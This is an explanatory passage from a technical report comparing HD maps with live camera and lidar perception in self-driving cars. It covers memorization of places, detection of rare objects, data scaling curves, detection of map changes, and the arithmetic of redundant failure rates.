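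The gap came almost entirely from places that the training drives had covered. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where an earlier training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Training the networks without teaching them to draw maps left DiffusionDrive's gap about the same and widened Latent TransFuser's, so a network can evidently memorize places just by learning to drive through them.

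In one left turn, the versions trained on separate streets planned a path that went too far left and off the road, even according to their own inferred maps. Better mapping alone would not have prevented this error, but a separate check of the plan against the map might have.

Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, a network that draws an explicit map, on nuScenes. Separating the training streets from the test streets cut its mapping score from 55.1 to 22.3 and raised its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. It is unknown how much of the rise in collisions came from the worse map, because the network also became worse at detecting vehicles and other objects, and the two versions were tested on different scenes.

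In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), researchers at Bosch, argue that tests on separated locations don't support the idea that driving networks memorize places to any important degree. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DrivoR did no worse on a newer version of NAVSIM that includes artificially rendered views. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on real recordings, and those networks lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which has no cameras and can't recognize a place, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the loss must have a cause other than memorization. The two groups' results may both be correct, since they used different networks and different kinds of scene. Nobody has yet shown whether the memory effect also occurs in rendered scenes.

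The main experiment by Löwens and colleagues bears more directly on the value of a stored map. They switched off DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. That information can show the shape of the road and how busy the place usually is, but not what is there now.

| What DrivoR had, besides its own motion and a route command | NAVSIM score |
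|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.9 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 |
| Live cameras | 93.7 |

Knowledge of the place added 18 points and nearly made up for the missing cameras. The memory-based version drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and the car's own speed often indicated that it was already braking. The same substitution worked much less well on Bench2Drive, a simulator test with longer routes and more demanding traffic, so the result doesn't show that a car could drive without cameras. It suggests that NAVSIM rewards knowing the road more than reacting to traffic, which makes a network's good score there weak evidence that it could cope with a rare event. The experiment also didn't measure how much the memories would add when the cameras are on, and a company would need that comparison to decide whether to keep its HD map.

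Moving a network to another country is a harder test. Schwarzkopf and colleagues ran seven driving networks trained on American and Asian data on scenes from German cities, without retraining them. More than half of the scenes were junctions, lane changes, night drives or otherwise out of the ordinary. Three networks trained on NAVSIM predicted the human driver's path over five seconds with an average error of 2.00 to 2.13 metres. A simple rule that kept the car's velocity constant, without using any information about the road, was off by 3.28 metres, and the other four networks did worse than the rule. The unfamiliar roads are only one of several possible causes of the errors, because the cameras also differed from those used in training, and most predictions ended at three seconds and had to be extended.

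### Bad weather, failed sensors and misleading scenes

These mapping tests all use working sensors, mostly in decent weather. Hubbertz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that driving datasets are skewed towards clear conditions, which makes networks trained on them less robust in bad ones. Even the low scores on KITScenes come from fairly easy conditions, because its validation scenes are mostly from summer and are drier than the rest of the dataset.

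MapBench, a benchmark from 2024, tested 31 mapping models on data altered to imitate bad weather and sensor failures, and their scores fell considerably. The models are now old, and the original nuScenes split may have inflated their scores on the unaltered data. The basic problem remains, because rain or a dead camera removes information and the network has to fill the gap using patterns it learned in training.

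Short interruptions to the car's view are easier to handle. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a white truck hides a crossroad. Their network, which carries information forward from earlier images, still draws the crossroad correctly, while a version that uses only the current image does not. Earlier images help only if the car had a clear view a moment before, so they wouldn't help with snow that had covered the lines all night.

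Even on a clear day, a network can wrongly fill in an unseen stretch of road with a common layout. In Singapore, SparseDrive approached a roadside drop-off zone that its cameras could not yet see. The version trained on streets separate from the test streets drew a plain straight road, as most roads are. Security researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that people can deliberately cause such mistakes with roadside objects or misleading scenes. An attacker would have to prepare a particular place, so this is probably a smaller everyday risk than weather or an unfamiliar layout. But the wrong road could look normal, so nothing in it would prompt the car's planner to slow down.

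## How well live perception recognises rare objects and events

A stored map could have given SparseDrive information about the drop-off zone, but not about a sofa in the lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye all depend on live perception to recognise such rare, temporary objects and events, so how well it works matters to all three companies' positions.

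Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a car recognises rare objects and events. In an invented example, a classifier labels a million objects, 1,000 of which are wheelchair users. It mislabels 500 of the wheelchair users and 500 of the other objects. Its overall accuracy is 99.9%, even though it gets half of the wheelchair users wrong.

### Why rare classes are harder

A network learns what a class of object looks like from examples, and a small set of examples shows only some of the ways the object can look. For example, thirty pictures of wheelchair users may include none taken at night or from behind.

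Training also favours common classes. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are over all the examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the correct class)

Suppose the network trains on the same million objects and gives the correct class a probability of 99% for each common object, such as a car or pedestrian, and 50% for each wheelchair user. The common objects contribute 999,000 × 0.01005, or about 10,040, to the total loss, and the wheelchair users contribute 1,000 × 0.693, or 693. Raising the 99% to 99.1% would reduce the total loss by about 1,010, whereas raising the 50% to 100% would reduce it by only 693.

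A classifier can also assign a high probability to the wrong class when an object is unlike anything in its training data. It typically produces a raw score for each class it knows, then converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. Suppose it knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and gives a kangaroo scores of 0, 1 and 4. The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 54.6, so it classifies the kangaroo as a pedestrian with a probability of 94%. The probability is high only because the kangaroo looks more like a pedestrian than like a car or cyclist, and a stricter threshold might not filter it out. The car would at least brake for a pedestrian. Many detectors also have a "background" class, and the outcome is worse if the kangaroo is assigned to it, because the car's software then has no object to brake for.

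### Scores for each class

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) made these errors easier to measure by sorting the object classes in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 into three groups, with many, a medium number or few examples, and scoring each group separately. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reported that CenterPoint, a lidar detector, scored 3.5 out of 100 on the rare classes in nuScenes and 30.2 on those in Argoverse 2. It attributes the gap to Argoverse 2 having more examples of each rare class. That is probably right, although the two datasets also differ in their classes and recordings.

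One simple remedy is to show the network the rare examples more often during training. The 2022 study did this with CenterPoint and also combined successive lidar scans. The score on Argoverse 2 rose by 14.4 points, with gains for both common and rare classes, but it's unclear how much each change contributed. Repetition gives the rare classes a larger share of the loss, but it adds no new examples, so a dataset with thirty wheelchair users still has only thirty, however often each is shown.

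Adding a second kind of sensor helped too. The camera-only detector FCOS3D did badly on every class, probably because it estimated distance poorly, but combining camera and lidar detections beat CenterPoint by 14.6 points on Argoverse 2 in the 2023 study. Lidar is good at locating an object, while a camera picks up the colour and texture that help identify it, so even a weak camera detector can contribute. These results support using both sensors, but the networks are old. FCOS3D dates from 2021, and newer camera networks estimate distance better.

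Larger tests are expensive because people have to label the objects. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of 3D detectors with up to 500 million parameters and more than 50 million driving examples, says that collecting and labelling data at massive scale is prohibitively expensive. It gives this as one of the main reasons it has been unclear how much detection improves with more data and larger networks.

### Objects the classifier can't name

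A car doesn't always need to identify an object to avoid it. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts which are filled, and often how their contents are moving. A sofa fills cells just as a van does, so the car can avoid it without a class for sofas.

To test fairly whether a network can detect unfamiliar objects, researchers would withhold a class from the training labels, then count how many objects of that class the network still finds and how many false alarms it raises. They would also have to remove training images that contain these objects, or the network could learn to treat the unlabelled objects as background.

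Occupancy prediction has trouble capturing small stationary objects. For this reason, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, adds a separate detector for them to a network that predicts occupancy three seconds ahead from cameras and lidar. The detector needs labelled examples, so recognising a metal bar on the road again depends on the car's training data.

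Lidar provides a more direct check, because it can detect a solid object whether or not the classifier's training data included one like it. Waymo adds that radar can detect things through heavy rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argued in August 2026 that camera-only systems can only "approximately match" a human driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. Waymo's lessons don't include a figure for how many more rare objects its cars detect with lidar and radar than without them.

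The car also can't decide what to do from a lidar return alone. A low object far away reflects only a few laser pulses, and steam or a drifting plastic bag can do the same, so braking for every unidentified object would mean many false alarms. Some obstacles have no fixed outline. Xu and colleagues point out that time to collision, a common measure of danger, is hard to calculate for a flock of birds.

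### Driving through rare scenes

Xu and colleagues built *WOD-E2E*, a set of 4,021 short clips, to test how a system drives in rare situations, not how many objects it can name. Entrants get video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go straight, left or right, but no lidar or HD map. The results therefore show how well camera-based live perception and planning work together. Some test clips come from cities that aren't in the training data.

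Raters score the planned driving as follows:

1. They find the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible.
2. Software generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. The raters choose three from a shortlist and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or delay.
3. A planner's path earns the full score of a rated path if it stays close enough. At about 40 km/h or faster, that means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five.
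4. Beyond those limits the score falls off exponentially, but the final score for a scene can't go below 4.

Suppose the best path has a score of 10, and the planner's path is 1.2 metres to one side of it after three seconds and 1.5 metres after five. The first deviation is 20% over the three-second limit, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The second is within the larger five-second limit, so it scores 10. The average is about 8.2, slightly above the best published result on the hidden test set.

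| System | Language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.14 |

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the last score and lists the best earlier results. The gain since Poutine entered the 2025 challenge is only 0.15 points. A high average can also include serious failures, because even a plan that turns the wrong way gets the minimum score of 4. A planner could score 4 in one scene out of ten and 8.6 in the rest, and still average about 8.1.

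In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in 151 of the validation scenes. Annotators compared each planned path with the one the human driver took, and marked whether the planned path added any of 32 threats taken from California's driver handbook. Poutine, which the researchers had to rebuild, added a threat in 65% of scenes, and RAP did in 51%. Even among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat.

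These percentages overstate the danger, partly because the list includes poor driving quality, which accounts for about half of Poutine's failures. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of scenes for Poutine and 9% for RAP. The test uses the human driver's path as the standard, so the human can't fail, and the test is a poor measure of how far the planners are behind people. The annotators also had to mark possible future dangers, and three researchers agreed in only 79% of scenes. But even 9% is far too high for an unsupervised car, given how often a large fleet encounters such scenes.

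The two planners also tended to fail in the same scenes. The sets of scenes in which they added a threat overlapped by 73%, whereas unrelated failures would have overlapped by roughly 40%. A second camera-based network of this sort would therefore be a weak check on the first.

*WOD-E2E* can't show why a plan failed. A car that passes too close to a fallen ladder may have failed to detect it, misjudged its distance or planned a poor path. The selection of scenes may also make the test easier. Waymo's filter relied largely on automatic labels from its own detection software, so objects that the software overlooked were less likely to be included. Searches with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, may have recovered some of the overlooked objects.

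### Models that reason about a scene

An officer's raised palm can mean "stop" to one driver and "wait there, I'll get to you" to another. To interpret it, the car has to account for where the officer is looking, what the other cars are doing and perhaps a crash behind the officer. Waymo says vision-language models help its cars with such scenes, including hand signals at a collision, but are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. They therefore only give hints to the faster system that drives. This seems sensible because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second a model takes to respond. Waymo reports no success rate for hand signals.

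Independent tests have had mixed results on how much reasoning in words helps. Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes a short explanation and then plans a path based partly on it. They varied how strongly the explanation influenced the path and ran each version through 300 ten-second scenes in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. A version passed a scene if it stayed on the road and caused no collision.

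| Influence of the written reasoning | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half strength | 254 | 10 |
| Full strength (the default) | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted while planning | 262 | 7 |

The reasoning probably helped, but each version drove each scene only once, so the nine-scene difference between no reasoning and full-strength reasoning could partly be luck. In a separate test of how closely planned paths matched recorded ones, removing the reasoning improved the match by 3.3%, and halving its influence improved it by 10.3%. So the model's explanations sometimes make its driving worse. In one scene, the explanation called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the car followed it off the recorded path. Seo and Joa cite a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's explanations matched the scene.

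The simulator scenes weren't chosen for rarity. On held-out scenes from *WOD-E2E*, the model scored 8.14 with the reasoning at a quarter of its normal influence, 8.24 at normal influence and 7.97 at double. A moderate amount of reasoning therefore helps only slightly, and too much lowers the score. RAP beat Poutine without a language model, so a good score doesn't require one.

General-purpose models are also poor at judging whether a path is dangerous. Sun and colleagues gave them scenes that at least one researcher had marked as containing an added threat, and asked whether the threat was real. ChatGPT 5.4-Mini was right half the time and identified only 8% of the real threats. A small model trained on similar judgements identified all of them, but its test can't have included more than about 15 scenes.

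None of these tests separately measures how well a system reads hand signals. *WOD-E2E* groups people in uniform directing traffic with road closures and damaged surfaces under "Construction", so a planner could score well in that category even if it cannot read hand signals.

### Collecting or generating rare examples

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that early evidence suggests end-to-end learning can handle the long tail of rare situations, which is a broader claim than the rare-scene results support. The main obstacle, they explain, is that a network learning to imitate human drivers struggles when it has few or no examples, and that people react inconsistently to unusual situations. To address this, they propose a second stage of training on difficult cases from the fleet and from simulation.

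Targeted collection works when there are enough examples to collect. Zheng and colleagues picked two kinds of manoeuvre on and off side roads that their network handled badly. Doubling the number of training examples of each, while keeping the whole dataset at 2 million, reduced the error in the planned path by between 9.7% and 16.9%. Using four times as many examples reduced it by between 22.8% and 32.9%.

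These are large gains for the effort. In the same study, the average error over all driving fell roughly in proportion to

(number of examples)^−0.188

At that rate, doubling the whole dataset would cut the average error by about 12%. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples had a similar effect on the manoeuvres the system handled poorly. A developer with a large fleet can therefore gain more by searching for its system's weak spots than by storing more ordinary driving. However, joining a main road from a side road is common, and a company may never find a thousand recordings of a rare event such as a sofa falling off a van.

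Synthetic scenes could make up for some of the shortage of rare examples. *OpenLongTail* (2026) starts with ordinary single-camera footage of rare events, such as dashcam videos, and generates the views that a self-driving car's other cameras would have recorded. It reports that training on the results made a driving model significantly more robust in simulation. Developers can therefore train on events that their own cars have never encountered. But the software has to invent whatever the dashcam didn't record, so a network could learn from a side street or a cyclist that wasn't there.

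Training on rare examples doesn't always improve a model much. When Xu and colleagues trained their simple baseline on the clips in *WOD-E2E*, its score on a similar internal test rose only from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras raised it by another 0.08.

### What the scaling curves imply

Developers who rely on live perception expect it to keep improving as they add data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this at NVIDIA by training a simple camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They kept the test roads separate from the training roads and measured how far the planned position was from the real one after three seconds. Their fitted curve was

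error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^−0.396

where 1 is roughly the error after 16 hours of data. The table shows how much data the network would need beyond 8,192 hours.

| Further cut in error | Extra driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

If the curve is right, even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%, because the curve's first term is constant. That limit depends partly on the network, since a larger one reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. Less common manoeuvres also remained harder. Lane changes made up 3% of the data, and after 8,192 hours the error on them was 1.54 metres, compared with 0.88 metres for staying in lane.

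Waymo's results are more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks on data from 447,000 hours of driving. As they trained larger networks on more data with more computing power, prediction errors fell steadily, and so did failures in simulation. But the networks received the positions of vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights from other software, so the study can't show whether more data helps a car recognise a strange object. The curve for prediction errors also flattened slightly, which may mean it was approaching a limit.

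The two studies that started from sensor data found less improvement in simulated driving. Naumann and colleagues saw no gain beyond 256 hours, when the car was leaving the drivable area about once per kilometre on simulated motorways. Zheng and colleagues found that gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Differences between simulated and real images may explain some of this. A network trained to imitate people also has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, because people seldom make those mistakes.

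An average error curve barely reflects performance in rare scenes. If rare scenes make up 0.03% of driving and start with the same error as the rest, doubling their error would raise the overall average by only 0.03%, too little for a developer watching the average to notice.

By a rough estimate, halving the error on one kind of rare scene would take about 40 times as many examples of it. This assumes that the error falls with the number of examples at the rate Zheng and colleagues found for driving as a whole, which is broadly consistent with their results for the two manoeuvres. A company with 10 recordings of an event would need 400. If the event happens once in 100 million miles, a fleet the size of Tesla's that captured one a week would take over seven years to collect the other 390, and a robotaxi fleet that met one every 20 weeks would take 150 years.

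Those waiting times are overestimates if networks can apply what they learn in one situation to another. Zheng and colleagues report that, with more data, their network learned to combine familiar elements to plan in new scenes. That ability should help with a cyclist riding the wrong way through road works, because the training data contain plenty of cyclists and cones. It is less likely to help with an object or gesture that resembles nothing in the data.

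## What happens when the map is wrong or disagrees with perception

A car with an HD map may not need to learn an unusual junction from examples, as long as the map matches the road and the car knows where it is on the map. If either condition fails, the map can cause a mistake that the car would not have made with live perception alone.

### How often roads change

In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) measured how quickly HD maps go out of date. They divided six American cities into 30-by-30-metre squares and used five months of driving by the fleet of Argo AI, a now-defunct self-driving company, to count the squares where lanes or pedestrian crossings had permanently changed. The last column of the table applies their rates to a 10-kilometre route, which crosses about 333 squares.

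| City | Squares changed in five months, per 1,000 | Changes on a 10 km route |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Argo's cars entered a changed square once in every 18,124 visits to a square, or about once every 540 kilometres if each visit covers 30 metres of road. That is much rarer than the table suggests, probably because many visits came before the change or after Argo had corrected its map. But if a robotaxi fleet drives 5 million miles a week, it would still enter about 15,000 changed squares in that time at the same rate.

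How much of a map is out of date at any moment depends on how quickly the company corrects it:

share out of date = rate of change × delay before correction

At Pittsburgh's rate, a six-month delay leaves about 8 squares in 1,000 out of date, and a two-week delay leaves 0.6. Dahlström (2021) writes in *The road to everywhere* that roadworks and similar changes make parts of a new map outdated by the time it is finished, and that driver-assistance systems that depend on the map need updates within a few weeks at most. He says two weeks is achievable, but he worked for the mapmaker atlatec and so had a reason to say so. The two weeks also start only when somebody learns of the change. The robotics company Nuro found that upkeep gets harder as the area of operation grows, with once-rare limitations becoming more frequent (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*).

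Lambert and Hays left out changes to traffic signs and all temporary changes, which they say are far more common in cities. They also didn't count mistakes annotators made when first drawing the map. Their figures therefore can't confirm the 0.1% error rate for stop-sign entries assumed in the earlier examples. The true rate could be higher or lower, and is surely higher near road works.

### Detecting a change from the car

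A car can't wait for the mapmaker if the road changed this morning. To test whether it could detect the change itself, Lambert and Hays published the first public dataset of real map changes, with 1,043 recorded drives, more than 200 of which pass a place where the map no longer fits. Their best detector works like this:

1. The software draws the stored map as it should look from the front camera.
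2. It uses lidar to remove any part of the map that another object hides from the camera.
3. It stacks the drawing on top of the camera image, sometimes with a second image that labels each pixel as road, lane marking or crossing.
4. A network examines the stack and decides whether map and road still match.

Real changes were too scarce for training, so the researchers altered correct maps, for example by adding or deleting a crossing, adding a bicycle lane or changing the colour of a lane line. They saved the real changes for the test.

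Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba tried a different method in *RTMap*. Their network takes each stored line or crossing and searches for it in the camera images. If the network's confidence in a stored feature stays low, the system treats that feature as outdated. They compared this method with the 2021 method on real changes to crossings.

| Detector and test | Changed places it flagged | Unchanged places it passed |
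|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Hays, best detector | 72% | 74% |
| Lambert and Hays, map only, no camera | 38% | 71% |
| 2021 method, crossings only | 40.0% | 68.2% |
| RTMap, crossings only | 48.9% | 66.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% in both columns. RTMap beats the older method on average, but it still misses more than half of the changed crossings, so Du and colleagues overstate its performance when they describe it as particularly sensitive to changes.

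False alarms are just as much of a problem. Suppose a car ran the best of these detectors once in each of 18,124 squares, each 30 metres on a side, and only one square had changed. The detector would have a 72% chance of flagging that square, but it would also flag about 4,700 unchanged ones. On average, only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real, and a car that slowed down for each one would do so every 115 metres or so. Lambert and Hays say such detectors are still far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

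Confirming an expected feature is probably easier than finding it unaided, which is a point in favour of maps. These results weaken that point, because the public detectors still confirm features badly. Companies with large fleets have far more real changes to train on, and their detectors may be much better. They can also combine reports from several cars, which removes random errors, though a shadow or a worn line may cause the same error in every car that passes. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version of this method on their golf cart. Their software accumulated the lines its network drew over many images, compared them with the stored map in 30-metre squares, and flagged the squares with poor agreement for a person to resolve.

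Artificial map changes are a poor substitute for real ones. Lambert and Hays's best detector averaged 84% on altered maps and 73% on real changes. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a related task, in which a network is given an old map and has to draw the current one. They trained networks on maps with missing, duplicated, mislabelled or warped features, and tested them where Nuro's 2020 and 2023 maps differed. A substantial gap between artificial and real changes remained, which they conclude limits the usefulness of such networks. *M3TR* (2024) suggests one reason: most artificial changes aren't logically consistent with the sensor data. For example, a program that shifts one lane line but not its neighbours may produce a road that nobody would build.

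The usual scores can also hide the problem. According to Lambert and Hays, about 90% of the scene still matches the map in a typical real change, so a network that copied the old map would get most of the scene right but miss the change. *Mind the map!* (2023) couldn't use the 2021 dataset to test map correction, because the dataset shows whether the old map fits but doesn't include the new one. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) drew the corrected maps by hand, made realistic outdated maps for training, and scored changed and unchanged parts separately. Training on these outdated maps significantly reduced the gap between artificial and real changes, so part of the earlier weakness came from poor training data.

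### A correct map in the wrong place

Even an accurate map can mislead a car if the car's estimated position is wrong. For example, a slip road with a stop sign may run beside a main road without one. If the estimate is 3 metres too far to one side, the software may apply the slip road's stop sign to a car on the main road, or let a car on the slip road pass the sign without stopping.

In tests on ordinary recordings, errors of that size across the road seem to be uncommon. Du and colleagues' system was off by 0.125 metres sideways on average, and by more than 0.256 metres in a tenth of cases. Its errors along the road were much larger, averaging 0.63 metres and exceeding 1.5 metres in a tenth of cases. This is probably because a lane line looks the same along its length, so the system can use it to work out the car's position across the road but not its distance from the junction. An error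 of 1.5 metres could leave the car's bumper over the stop line, or on a crossing just past it.

The displacement caused by a heading error grows with distance. At 100 metres, a heading error of 0.3 degrees, about the average for the same system, moves a stored feature sideways by half a metre. An error of 2.5 degrees moves it by 4.4 metres, more than the width of a lane. In Shon and colleagues' experiment at Nissan, random heading errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees cut the network's score to 37.3 even when its position was perfect, slightly below the 37.8 that the same network scored with no stored lines.

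An outdated map can also make the car's estimate of its position less accurate, because the car may line itself up with markings that have moved. Du and colleagues' system had an average sideways error of 0.163 metres when it used every stored feature. Ignoring the features it classified as outdated reduced the error slightly, to 0.125 metres.

An outdated map can also look like an error in the car's estimate of its position. If the stored lane lines appear half a metre to the left of the painted ones, either the city has moved the lanes or the car has misjudged its position. Checking kerbs, poles and buildings against the map can distinguish the two, because a position error shifts them all by the same half metre, while a lane change affects only the paint. Lambert and Hays assumed that the car's position was accurate, so their detector would probably do worse on a car with an uncertain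 position estimate.

### Which source the car should follow

When the map shows a stop sign that the cameras don't detect, the sign may be gone or something may be blocking it. The lidar step in Lambert and Hays' detector helps distinguish these cases. At the junction with the tree, lidar would detect leaves in front of the sign's stored position, so the cameras' failure to detect the sign is no reason to doubt the map. If the lidar beams pass straight through that position, the sign is probably gone.

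Stopping for a sign that has gone costs a few seconds and carries some risk from behind. Driving past a new one could kill somebody. Unfortunately, the calculation that let a trusted map overrule a missed detection also works in reverse. Suppose the map shows no sign on an approach, and that such gaps in the map are wrong only 0.1% of the time. The detector again finds 98% of signs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of approaches without one. Out of 100,000 such approaches:

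1. 100 have a sign that the map lacks, and the detector reports 98 of them.
2. 99,900 have no sign, and the detector reports one anyway on about 100.
3. So the detector reports a sign on about 198 approaches, and 98 of those signs are real. That is 49.5%.

A car that acted on the more likely answer would ignore the sign by a narrow margin and drive past 98 real ones. A better map makes this worse. If the gaps were wrong only 0.01% of the time, the detector would report about 10 real signs and 100 false ones, so the chance of a reported sign being real would fall to about 9%.

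The car shouldn't simply go with the likelier answer, because the two mistakes don't cost the same. If *p* is the chance that the sign is real, the car should stop when

*p* × cost of running a real sign > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless stop

If running the sign is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. It would then stop at both 49.5% and 9%, so the map would not prevent it from stopping in either case. But the ratio depends on the situation. If the car would have to brake hard in front of a lorry, the ratio might be only 10 to 1, and the threshold would rise to just over 9%. With the more reliable map, the car would then drive past the sign.

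If false alarms on two images were unrelated, a second report of a stop sign would raise the chance that the sign is real from 49.5% to 99.9%. In practice, a reflection in a shop window may fool the detector in both images, and at 50 km/h the car travels 7 metres in each half-second of waiting. Using evidence that the map might be wrong works better. If the car has just passed cones and a warning sign, its software should no longer treat the map as 99.9% reliable. If the chance of an unmapped stop sign near road works is, say, 5%, a single report from the same detector makes it 98% likely that the sign is real.

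The same reasoning gives different answers for other features.

| Conflict | Safer choice | Cost if that choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only one source shows a stop sign | Stop, as gently as the distance allows | A short delay; some risk from behind |
| The speed limits differ | Obey the lower one | Slow driving |
| The map shows a traffic light that the cameras can't find | Slow down and treat the signal as dark | A delay at a junction with no light |
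| Only one source shows a pedestrian crossing | Be ready to give way | A little time |
| The sensors detect a barrier across a mapped lane | Believe the sensors | A needless stop or detour |
| The lanes are in different places | Slow down, follow cones and other traffic, or ask for help | Possibly a car in the oncoming lane |

In the last row, neither the map nor the cameras can be trusted by default. The map may show last week's lanes, and the cameras may be detecting old lane markings that the road crew failed to remove. Slowing down gives the car more time to compare the two, but it doesn't show which lane is right.

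Many research systems leave the choice between map and perception to a neural network. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025), on which Nissan's system is built, combines a stored map with its own recent predictions without first estimating how reliable either is. Its developers trained it with imperfect maps and with no map to prepare it for bad ones. Bateman and colleagues used the stored lines as the network's starting guesses, which it then adjusted to fit the sensor data. A network can learn clues too subtle for any table, such as the look of fresh asphalt. However, training rewards these networks for drawing the road accurately and doesn't treat ignoring a real stop sign as 1,000 times worse than imagining one. The planner has to add that weighting, and it can do so only if it receives the conflict between the map and the sensor data, not just a single merged map.

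### Whether two sources multiply safety

Supporters of maps can argue that two imperfect sources make a very safe pair. Suppose every approach in a test has a stop sign. Live perception misses 1 sign in 100, the map lacks 1 in 1,000, and the car stops if either source shows a sign. It then runs a sign only when both fail. If the failures are unrelated, that happens at

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

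of approaches, or 10 times in a million.

The example can also include road works, which affect 1% of approaches. (These rates are invented too.) On those approaches, the map lacks 9% of the signs because crews have just put them up, and perception misses 20% because the signs stand low among barriers and machines. To keep the overall miss rates at 1 in 1,000 for the map and 1 in 100 for perception, the map has to be about ten times better on all other approaches, and perception slightly better.

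| Per million approaches | Road works | Everywhere else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Signs missing from the map | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Signs that perception misses | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Both fail | 180 | 0.8 | about 181 |

At road works, the map is missing 900 signs, and perception misses 20% of those, or 180. Elsewhere, the map is missing 100 signs, and perception misses 0.81% of those (its rate there is 8,000 in 990,000), or 0.8. The car now runs a sign about once in 5,500 approaches, nearly always at road works. That is 18 times as often as multiplying the two overall error rates predicts, although neither source has become less reliable overall. A company that measured each source separately and multiplied the results would not detect the increase.

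Even so, the map is well worth having in this example. Without it, the car would run 10,000 signs per million approaches instead of 181. The map reduces the number of signs run by a factor of 55, though the factor would be 1,000 if the map and perception failed independently.

Road works are the clearest common cause of disagreement between map and perception. Zhang and colleagues met a small real case at a campus junction under construction, where the old satellite map was out of date. Their network correctly drew one narrowed stretch of road but distorted another part because orange traffic delineators hid it. Snow hides the lane lines from the cameras and may bury the landmarks the car uses to locate itself, so the car can misplace itself on a map that is still correct.

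The map should help when a stop sign has fallen, since the cameras can't find the sign but drivers presumably still have to stop. If the map is crowdsourced, though, enough cars may report the sign missing for the software to delete it from the map before the city puts it back up. Neither the map nor the cameras would then show a sign. The map and the perception system can also share errors through training. Bieder uses HD maps to label training images automatically. If the mapmakers regularly leave out some small kind of sign, a network trained on those labels may learn to ignore it too.

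Mobileye makes the best-known argument for multiplying failure rates, though about sensors rather than maps. In its True Redundancy design, one subsystem models the surroundings using only cameras and another using only radar and lidar, and each is meant to support safe driving on its own. If each failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Much of the appeal is that a company could test each subsystem to the 10,000-hour standard, which takes far less driving than testing the whole system to the 100-million-hour standard.

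Shashua and two colleagues set out the argument formally in 2017, requiring only that joint failures happen at most *c* times as often as complete independence would predict. In the road-works example *c* is about 18, which would reduce 100 million hours to about 5.6 million, still a large gain over one subsystem. But *c* is hard to determine. Joint failures are supposed to be extremely rare, so measuring how often they happen could take much of the driving that the argument was meant to save. If both subsystems load the same map, an error in it can also affect both.

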